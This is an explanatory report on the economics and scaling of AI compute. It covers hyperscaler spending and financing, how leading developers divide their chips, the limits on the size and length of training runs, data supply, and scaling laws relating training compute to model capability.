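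Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. That is almost 1% of the world's economic output, or 3% of US GDP. Epoch AI separately estimated that investment in US data centers, including their computers and networks, was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. This is lower than the 3% figure mainly because it excludes spending in other countries. Epoch AI calculated it by adding up data center construction, networking equipment and any spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend. If companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI servers, this method underestimates AI spending.

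### How much computing power the money buys

The computing power added each year equals spending times the computing power a dollar buys, so their growth factors multiply. If spending grows 70% a year and a dollar buys 30% to 40% more computing power each year, additions grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 a year (1.7 × 1.3 and 1.7 × 1.4). If computing power per dollar instead improves at the 49% a year measured since 2023, the factor is 2.5, which matches the recent growth rate of chip sales.

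The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of spending growth, assuming that chips remain the same share of capital spending. The factors are averages over several years, because computing power per dollar improves mainly when a new generation of chips arrives.

| Growth in spending per year | Additions if chips per dollar improve 30% | 40% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
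| 23% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 70% | 2.2 times | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 2.6 times | 2.8 times | 3.0 times |

The 23% a year in the second row is about how fast the cash generated by the hyperscalers' businesses has been growing. If they could spend only that cash, additions would still grow, but by less than a factor of two each year.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before it invests any. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of that year. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date shifted the projection by only about three months in either direction.

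The projection was accurate for the group, but Alphabet and Meta crossed sooner than projected. The table compares the projected dates with what happened in the third quarter. The third-quarter figures come from Murugaboopathy, Meta, Finance.ua and IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026).

| Company | Capital spending, Q3 2026 | Operating cash flow, Q3 2026 | Difference | Projected crossing |
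|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | $42.4 billion | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $42.3 billion | −$9.1 billion | Q1 2027 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $32.8 billion | −$2.1 billion | Q3 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $63.8 billion | +$18.6 billion | Q3 2028 |

Oracle's capital spending had overtaken its operating cash flow earlier, and was 174% of it in the year to May. A single quarter's figures may not be typical, though. Alphabet's cash flow was lower than usual because it paid $5.2 billion for a European fine, and Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter.

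All five companies are profitable, so they have several ways to cover the gap. They freed $68 billion by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but they have few buybacks left to cut. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, while Alphabet borrowed about $29 billion and sold $12.4 billion of shares. Meta plans to sell $97.5 billion of shares, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Alphabet had $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover a shortfall as large as the third quarter's every quarter for about seven years.

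But if spending kept growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, the five companies' shortfall would reach about $370 billion in 2027 and more than $1 trillion in 2028. Professional forecasts are lower. An analyst quoted in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) expects a shortfall of about $600 billion through 2028 for the four largest hyperscalers.

Financial Express reports that JPMorgan expects global spending on AI infrastructure to be $900 billion in 2026 and $5.5 trillion "by 2030". Spending would have to grow 57% a year if the larger figure is for 2030 alone, but only 10% a year if it is the total for 2026 through 2030.

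Investors have become more cautious. Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever after its October results, and Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. Still, Alphabet expects its spending to rise significantly in 2027, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects Amazon to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Hyperscalers' spending therefore looks unlikely to fall in 2027, but these plans don't guarantee another year of 70% growth.

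### When leading developers have taken up the existing chips

You's argument for a slowdown starts from the fact that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world's. Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. Leading developers can outpace the world because they still use less than half of its AI computing power, so they can take over chips that other companies would have used. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2.

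Developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute forever. In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's.

If the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30% to 49% a year, worldwide capital spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1 every year for additions of computing power to keep quadrupling.

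If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. If it grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, it would reach almost $20 trillion, nearly a fifth of what the world now produces in a year. You concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI made the economy grow much faster. Even at the recent growth rate of 70% a year, spending would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030.

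The argument is strong because it needs no assumption about AI's profitability. The timing is less certain. Developers may take longer to absorb the other chips if cloud companies have already promised those chips to other customers under long contracts, or if other users outbid the developers. Growth in the developers' compute would then slow sooner. Even so, AI progress probably wouldn't stop, since developers could still use better chips and train new models with the compute they had.

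### Why investors might wait between steps

In September 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth would slow because larger projects take longer. Investors don't know whether a system a thousand times larger would pay for itself, and a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. The hardware for the second phase of the first Colossus data center cost nearly $10 billion, and a system a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

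Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time and check the returns before paying for the next increase. Each step takes longer than the last, because lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Investors spending around $300 billion would wait four to five years for new chip factories.

By one estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold each year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Adjusting for longer lead times moves the estimated date to about 2035.

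Most of this delay depends on investors waiting for results. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold increases. If each increase added a year to the lead time only once, the cluster would be about two years late. The projected delay is five years because the waits accumulate from one step to the next.

So far, investors have not waited for earlier projects to pay off before funding new ones. OpenAI expected to triple its compute spending in 2026, to $50 billion, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Hyperscalers doubled their capital spending before most of the data centers they had started in 2025 could earn anything. They can judge demand from the chips they already run, so they don't need to finish one project before they start the next.

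Some lead times have also turned out shorter than expected. Edelman and Ho cited late 2029 or 2030 as the date when Meta's Hyperion site would exceed 1.5 GW, but Epoch now expects it to have 1.6 GW of IT power by January 2028. Edelman and Ho had allowed for shorter lead times, noting that SpaceXAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days and that a government could speed up construction with enough money. They also thought each tenfold increase might add as little as four months. Their argument is more convincing for chip factories, which are hard to speed up, and the current shortage of chips and memory fits it well.

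### What happens when spending stops growing?

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) calculates how slowly the largest training systems would grow once their owners stopped increasing their budgets. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nesov expected its Abilene site to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 system. That is growth of 3.55 times a year. Nesov's forecast of 1.1 × 10^21 operations per second with 16-bit numbers was close to the roughly 10^21 that Abilene's current 1.02 million H100e provide.

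Higher spending accounts for most of this growth. A leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the system at Abilene costs $22 billion to $28 billion, so the cost is multiplying by 2.35 a year. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion barely plausible and thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become much more capable by then.

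If spending levels off, computing power will grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar improves, about 1.4 times a year. At 3.55 times a year, computing power would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4 times a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years, until about 2050. Nesov later suggested 2045, assuming spending would keep rising by about 10% a year after inflation.

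The budgets are less daunting now than when Nesov wrote. Amazon's capital spending for 2026 alone is well above $140 billion, so a large company could afford the 2028 system if it concentrated its spending there. But $770 billion is about what all five hyperscalers together will spend in 2026 on everything they build. The 2028 system would also have about 15 million H100e, roughly three times as many as the largest single site Epoch expects at the end of that year, so its owner would have to spread it over several sites.

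Lower profit margins for chip designers could speed up growth for a while, because developers would get more chips for the same money. Nesov estimates that these margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them entirely would give a one-time saving of less than three of the 22 years. But chip designers and manufacturers pay for research out of their sales, so if sales stopped growing, chips might improve by less than a factor of 1.4 a year.

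Nesov does not think this slowdown is the most likely outcome. It would happen only if AI fails to bring in enough money to justify larger systems and nothing else speeds up chip production. The calculation is most useful for showing how much of the recent growth comes from rising budgets, which can't rise forever, and how little growth would remain once they stop rising.

### Can AI developers borrow the money?

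AI developers have far less cash than the hyperscalers, yet they plan to use hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines how Anthropic arranged for others to pay upfront. In November 2025 the company announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Hutcheson identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

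About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal, borrows from investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo. It buys the systems, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses Anthropic's payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining loss, up to a reported $29 billion, under a guarantee that applies to $30 billion of the debt.

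| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The 8.5% part is the best evidence of what lenders think of Anthropic itself. These lenders put in $4.5 billion without a guarantee and get their money back only after the others, so they depend on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks. A2's rate is 2.75 percentage points lower than B's because A2 is guaranteed and is repaid before B, so the guarantee alone is worth less than 2.75 points. Even if Anthropic had to pay the full difference on the $24 billion, the extra interest would be only $660 million a year.

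Repaying the $34.5 billion in equal installments over five years, at an average interest rate of about 6%, would cost roughly $8 billion a year. That was almost all of Anthropic's annualized revenue when it announced the plan, but about a sixth of its annualized revenue by May 2026. The lenders were therefore betting on rapid growth, and that growth came before most of the payments were due.

Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. At each site, a separate company borrows the money, builds the data center and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that makes the capacity available to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the initial lease runs for ten years, but the debt still carries 7.75% interest. Hutcheson suspects this is partly because construction could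 run late and Google's promise has limits.

Lenders release the money for the TPUs in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so that the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could sell. Unlike the steps Edelman and Ho had in mind, these stages don't depend on whether AI is profitable.

Hutcheson concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on developers' compute. Anthropic's case supports this for 2026 and 2027 but is much weaker evidence about 2029. Guarantees cover 87% of the TPU debt, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic could have borrowed that share on its own. Anthropic was also growing unusually fast, and lenders might treat a slower-growing developer differently.

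Guarantees are also harder to provide at a larger scale. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028 for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost up to $700 billion. If Broadcom covered the same share as before, it would guarantee around $600 billion, about nine years of its AI chip revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Its exposure at any one time would be smaller because developers gradually repay the debt, but Broadcom would probably still need other guarantors.

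All the guarantors could run into trouble at once. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might miss payments just as used TPUs lost value and Broadcom sold fewer new ones. Google would face the same fall in demand while already spending more than its operating cash flow. Guarantees spread the risk of one developer failing much better than the risk of the whole market shrinking.

### Will customers pay for it?

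Borrowing only postpones payment, so over several years the money has to come from customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% from a year earlier and Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39%. These figures overlap because AI developers pay much of their revenue to cloud companies for compute.

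Another way to judge demand is to count the tokens that customers want AI to process. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that potential demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second, and that Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion. These ranges overlap too much to establish a shortage today. But the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, had been growing about tenfold a year, while capacity had been growing 3.4-fold.

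The demand range comes from a calculation about programmers. There are about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily. Epoch calculated how many tokens they would need if they all used AI as heavily as staff at Meta or some engineers at Apple, who may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on it. Few employers would pay that much for every engineer, so the upper end of the range is better understood as a possible market than as current demand.

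Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue, since providers give many tokens away or produce them with small, cheap models. Finance.ua reports that Google has yet to earn as much from advertising on AI answers and its Gemini chatbot as from ordinary search links. More recent token growth has been slower by at least one measure. IBTimes UK reports that in October 2026 Alphabet was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for developers who use its models in their own software, a little over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still slightly faster than the growth in capacity.

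If demand grows faster than capacity, prices should rise, and each chip will earn more. This had begun by May, when renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. Higher prices help pay for new chips, but they also encourage customers to switch to smaller models, which limits how much developers can charge.

Sustaining the current level of spending requires a lot of revenue. If companies spend $1 trillion a year on equipment that lasts five years, they eventually have to replace $1 trillion of equipment every year. They therefore need at least that much annual revenue from AI, plus enough to cover electricity, staff and interest. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $72 billion of annualized revenue in the spring of 2026. That would have to double nearly four times to reach $1 trillion, although cloud services and advertising can contribute part of the total.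 Anthropic's revenue more than quadrupled in the first five months of the year, so reaching $1 trillion is possible. But if spending keeps growing 70% a year, the revenue needed to support it doubles about every 16 months.

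## How much of the new compute can go into training one model?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 11% of the world's operating AI compute, and about half of that went to research. Final training runs took roughly a tenth of its research spending in 2024, the only year with an estimate. If that share still applied, OpenAI's final runs used about 0.5% of the world's AI compute. The largest training runs can grow faster or more slowly than the world's stock of chips, depending on whether these shares rise or fall.

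### The leading developers' share

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the five US developers that probably have the most compute. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's documentation. The last column assumes that installation takes one quarter, which would mean 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth | Share of operating compute, end of 2025 |
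|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 million H100e | 1.74 million | 4.5 times | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 3.8 times | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 5.7 times | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 4.0 times | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 million | 0.62 million | 3.0 times | 4% |
| All five | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | 4.2 times | 38% |

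OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had 22% of operating compute, or 30% if installation takes two quarters and only 12 million H100e were running. The longer delay would also raise the share of all five to 51%, but that is an overestimate, because Google and Meta would then have had fewer of their own chips running. Josh You's judgment that the five probably had less than half therefore seems right. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are rough, though, and the true value for either could be more than 60% higher.

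Google Cloud's customers, smaller AI developers, and companies that run freely available models use much of the rest. So do recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that these systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs.

The five developers' compute grew by a factor of 4.2 in 2025, while the world's stock grew by a factor of 2.9. Theirs grew faster because their share of all the compute sold up to then rose from 21% to 31%. A rising share can add only a limited amount of further growth, since going from 38% of operating compute to all of it would multiply the five developers' compute by 2.6, or about 1.4 doublings.

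In You's earlier example, leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. The five developers together started with 38%, and at the same growth rates they would reach 80% in about two and a half years, by the middle of 2028. They may not get that far, because Meta and Google earn a lot from advertising and have good reason to keep chips for it.

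A developer can also gain compute by renting it from another developer. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100e, to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. Like Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, this deal leaves the five developers' total compute unchanged. It can still make the largest training run bigger, because the size of that run depends on how much compute a single developer controls.

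Anthropic's share has probably kept rising. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, its spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about three times what it spent on compute the year before. If a dollar buys 30% to 40% more computing power each year, Anthropic's compute would grow roughly fourfold again.

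### Customers, experiments and final runs

The share of compute spending that goes to research varies widely between developers, as the next table shows. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, and its 2026 figures come from its stock market filing, as analyzed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Research | Research share |
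|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | About 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use | At least 66% |

Serving more users doesn't have to reduce the share of compute that goes to research. OpenAI's research share fell as it gained users, but Anthropic's rose while its revenue grew 14-fold in a year. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, and free access took up to another 7%. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, which means it turned business away while keeping most of its chips for its own work.

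However, the incentive to move chips from research to serving customers is strong. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion while spending $2.4 billion on serving them, or almost $7 for each dollar spent. Additional capacity would earn less per dollar, since Anthropic would probably have to lower prices to fill it, but using chips for research still means giving up a lot of revenue.

Anthropic's 66% also includes the compute its own staff use when they run Claude, which could become a large share. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. These agents may speed up research, but the chips that run them can't be used for training at the same time.

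There is no public estimate of how much of either company's research compute has gone into final runs since 2024. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, had shares of 12% and 23%. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works, and could use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax's share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't. Leaving out the final runs for its video models would also lower MiniMax's share to about 12%, although that figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes the experiments for those models. A tenth is a reasonable starting guess for a leading developer, but it is based on one company in one year.

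Developers have good reason to spend so much on experiments, because a final run commits a large amount of compute to one set of methods and mistakes are expensive. Anthropic warns investors that a run can take weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

A developer can do a large training run with a tenth of its research compute for the year, for example by using 40% of its research chips for three months. If its compute quadruples every year, a run that would need 40% of its chips today would need only 10% of them a year later, so the developer can often do a bigger run with less disruption by waiting. If its compute stopped growing, a bigger run would have to take chips from customers or experiments.

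### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. They fall short because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because hardware fails.

SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available in mid-2026. If it used all of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization, the result would depend on the number format:

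- With 16-bit numbers: 1.1 × 10^6 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP
- With 8-bit numbers, which run twice as fast: 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so even the smaller figure is about 190 times as large. In a May filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. The calculation gives a rough upper limit for a 100-day run there, since SpaceXAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

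The next table turns the formula around and shows how many H100e a 100-day run of a given size would need at 40% utilization.

| Training run | FLOP | H100e needed, 16-bit | H100e needed, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 5,900 | 2,900 |
| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10^26 | 150,000 | 73,000 |
| Earlier estimate for the largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 380,000 | 190,000 |
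| Run that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 59 million | 29 million |

Utilization of 40% is generous. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that exchanges data more slowly. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in an appendix. At 10% utilization, SpaceXAI's chips would perform only 1.9 × 10^27 8-bit operations in 100 days. As developers spend more of their training time on reinforcement learning, they will get fewer FLOP from the same number of chips, even though the chips are in use for just as long and cost as much.

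Anthropic's spending gives a rough check on the estimate for 2026. If final training runs took a tenth of the $5.9 billion it spent on research and internal compute in half a year, they cost about $590 million. At $1.50 to $2 an hour for each H100e, that pays for 300 to 400 million hours, or about 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit format at 40% utilization. This is close to the estimate of 1.3 × 10^27, but the agreement may be partly luck because the tenth is OpenAI's share from 2024.

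Better checks are hard to find because developers now rarely publish their training compute. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Other companies had far more compute by then and may well have trained larger models without saying so. Epoch AI also has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the trend of fivefold annual growth in training compute is based mainly on older models. Developers also rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch often has to infer this from their power use and spending.

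### What a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-4 did. That is about the same increase as between GPT-4 and GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text.

A nine-month run of this size, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization, would need about 21 million H100e, roughly all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. With 8-bit numbers, which Epoch expected developers to use by 2030, it would need about 11 million. The second figure is more realistic, but still six times OpenAI's entire compute at the end of 2025.

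How soon one developer could spare 11 million H100e depends on its share of the world's chips and on how much of that share it uses for the run. The next table assumes that the world's stock starts at 40 million H100e in September 2026 and that the developer has 20% of it. It also assumes three months for installation and nine months for training.

| Part of the developer's chips used for the run | World stock needed | Run finished if the stock grows 2.5 times a year | Run finished if sales stay at 32 million H100e a year |
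|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 107 million H100e | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 25% | 214 million | Mid-2029 | Early 2033 |
| 10% | 535 million | Mid-2030 | Early 2043 |

If growth continues at 2.5 times a year, a developer that uses a tenth of its chips finishes less than two years after one that uses half. The delay rises to more than a decade if sales stay flat. Developers can therefore divide their chips among many uses without much delay while the stock is growing quickly, but if growth stopped, they would have to concentrate their chips to keep increasing the size of their largest runs.

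Epoch's 2024 report, in estimating the power available, assumed that a single training run would use about a quarter of US AI data center capacity. That is much more concentrated than at the end of 2025, when all of OpenAI's research together used between 5% and 6% of the world's operating compute.

### How long can a run last?

A developer that can't get more chips can run the ones it has for longer. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, based on 38 large language models that Epoch AI studied. Extending a run from 100 days, about the length of GPT-4's, to nine months multiplies its training compute by 2.7.

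Beyond that, a longer run tends to produce a worse model than a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same day, because the later run can use newer chips and better training methods. Epoch estimates that each year, hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these make a dollar spent on training about four times as effective after a year (1.35 × 3 = 4.05).

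Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date and lasts *L* years. A longer run does more computing, in proportion to *L*, but it uses chips and methods that are *L* years old at the finish. Its value is then proportional to

*L* × 4.05^(−*L*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch's central estimate. The best length for a run is shorter when methods improve faster. It would be less than six months if methods improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, and about a year if they only doubled.

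If the recent trend continues, runs will reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch's range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. After four years of slower growth, training compute would be lower by a factor of almost four.

Developers can exceed this limit by adding new chips to a run in progress. They can also return to an old model and give it more reinforcement learning with newer methods, as OpenAI seems to have done with the pretrained model behind GPT-4o. The total compute used to train a model can keep growing for years this way, although the earliest training will have used outdated methods.

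### Several sites and the delays inside a run

A run that needs 11 million H100e won't fit in any data center now under construction, since the largest is projected to have 5.1 million at the end of 2028, so the developer would have to train the model across several sites. It can put a copy of the model at each site, have each copy process different text, and then combine the changes each site calculates so that all the copies stay identical. Google probably trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data center.

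The sites exchange these changes once per training step, so fast links can handle even a very large model. For a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the changes would total 160 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Epoch expected links between data centers to carry 4 to 20 quadrillion bits per second. At the slower speed, the transfer would take 0.04 seconds, and the signal would take another 0.01 seconds to cross 2,000 kilometers of optical fiber. Both delays are short if a step lasts several seconds.

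Delays between chips in the same data center are harder to avoid because they occur many times in each step. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before. After the last layer, the calculation has to go back through them all to work out how to change the parameters. Extra chips can process more text in each step, but they can't remove these delays.

Beyond a certain amount of text per step, called the critical batch size, adding more text improves each step very little. Larger models also need more steps, which must run one after another. A nine-month run lasts about 24 million seconds, so if each step took at least five seconds, the run could have at most about 4.7 million steps, however many chips the developer had.

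The next table shows Epoch's 2024 estimates of the largest run that each of these limits would allow by 2030, along with its estimate for the supply of data.

| Limit | Largest run | Compared with 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Links between sites | 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 1.5 to 100 times |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 15 to 500 times |
| Supply of data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 0.3 to 1,000 times |

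If these estimates are right, neither links nor delays between chips should prevent a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. But reinforcement learning adds a different delay, because the model produces each attempt one token at a time and the developer can't score an attempt until it is finished. An attempt of 100,000 tokens at 60 tokens per second takes 28 minutes. If every update had to wait that long, only about 14,000 updates would fit into nine months. Developers can avoid much of the waiting by starting new attempts before the previous update is complete, but those attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

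### When text runs short

Data is the only limit in the table that could rule out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the supply. Epoch expected 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens to be available, after accounting for low-quality text and the fact that text could be reused in training.

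Data needs grow more slowly than compute, because developers use extra compute both to make the model larger and to train it on more text. In Epoch's estimates, 50 times as much data is enough for a training run with about 3,300 times as much compute, so data needs grow roughly with the square root of compute. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 730 trillion tokens, which is nearly twice Epoch's low estimate of the supply but less than 4% of its high estimate.

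Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text because the model learns from its own attempts, but it requires tasks whose results a computer or another model can score. Such tasks are plentiful in mathematics and programming and much scarcer in work where quality is a matter of judgment. A developer may therefore have enough compute for more reinforcement learning but too few good tasks to use it on.

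Training data written by AI models, called synthetic data, could also extend the supply, and Epoch speculated that the increase could be substantial. Synthetic data helps only if the developer can filter out errors and repetition.

Both methods use compute to produce data. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it with a model of the same size, but chips run at lower utilization during generation. If utilization is half as high, generating a token takes about two-thirds as much chip time as training on it. A developer that generated four tokens for each one it kept would then use about 2.7 times as much chip time for generation as for training.

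These choices also affect the reported size of a run. The compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning counts toward training, while the compute used to make synthetic data beforehand counts toward experiments. Two developers could therefore use the same number of chips for the same time and produce equally good models, but the one that relied more on synthetic data would appear to have used much less training compute.

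## How does capability respond to more training compute?

A forecast of AI progress depends not only on how large training runs become but also on how much models improve with more training compute. Pretraining directly reduces prediction error, which falls slowly and regularly as compute grows. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has grown much faster, and since 2024 that growth has sped up more than the growth in compute seems to explain.

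### Scaling laws

CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, defines scaling laws as mathematical relationships between an AI system's performance and inputs such as model size, data and compute. The best-known law concerns the loss, a measure of prediction error. During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that did come next. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that the loss falls as a power of training compute, *C*:

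loss ∝ *C*^(−α)

Under this law, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, so equal gains need equal multiples of compute.

The exponent α is small. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that halving the loss, from 6 to 3, took a million times as much compute. That implies an α of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a 10,000-fold increase, like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, lowers it by 37%. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that he would have thought of this as a "pretty bad scaling relationship".

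It looks less bad in other units, because the loss is a logarithm. A model with a loss of 6 gives the correct token a probability of about 0.25% (as a geometric average), while a model with a loss of 3 gives it about 5%, or 20 times as much. Some researchers prefer to report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 cuts perplexity from about 400 to 20. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress.

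### Why lower error is not the same as usefulness

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it gives little sign of when a model will acquire a particular skill. CeSIA gives the example of Parti, an image generator trained at several sizes. Given the same prompt, the version with 3 billion parameters can't spell the words in the picture, but the version with 20 billion can.

Small improvements also matter more in long tasks. If a model has to get every step right and succeeds at 99% of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing 138. Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of the task, although few users would notice the difference on any single step. (Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so this is a simplification.)

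Ord distinguishes the scaling law from two things people often confuse with it: how fast developers increase the pretraining compute of their best models, and the practical value of each tenfold increase. The law can hold perfectly while the other two decline, and Ord thinks this has happened. In his view, pretraining compute now grows less than threefold a year, after growing more than tenfold in earlier years, and each tenfold increase brings less practical benefit, possibly because developers have already used the best text, such as books.

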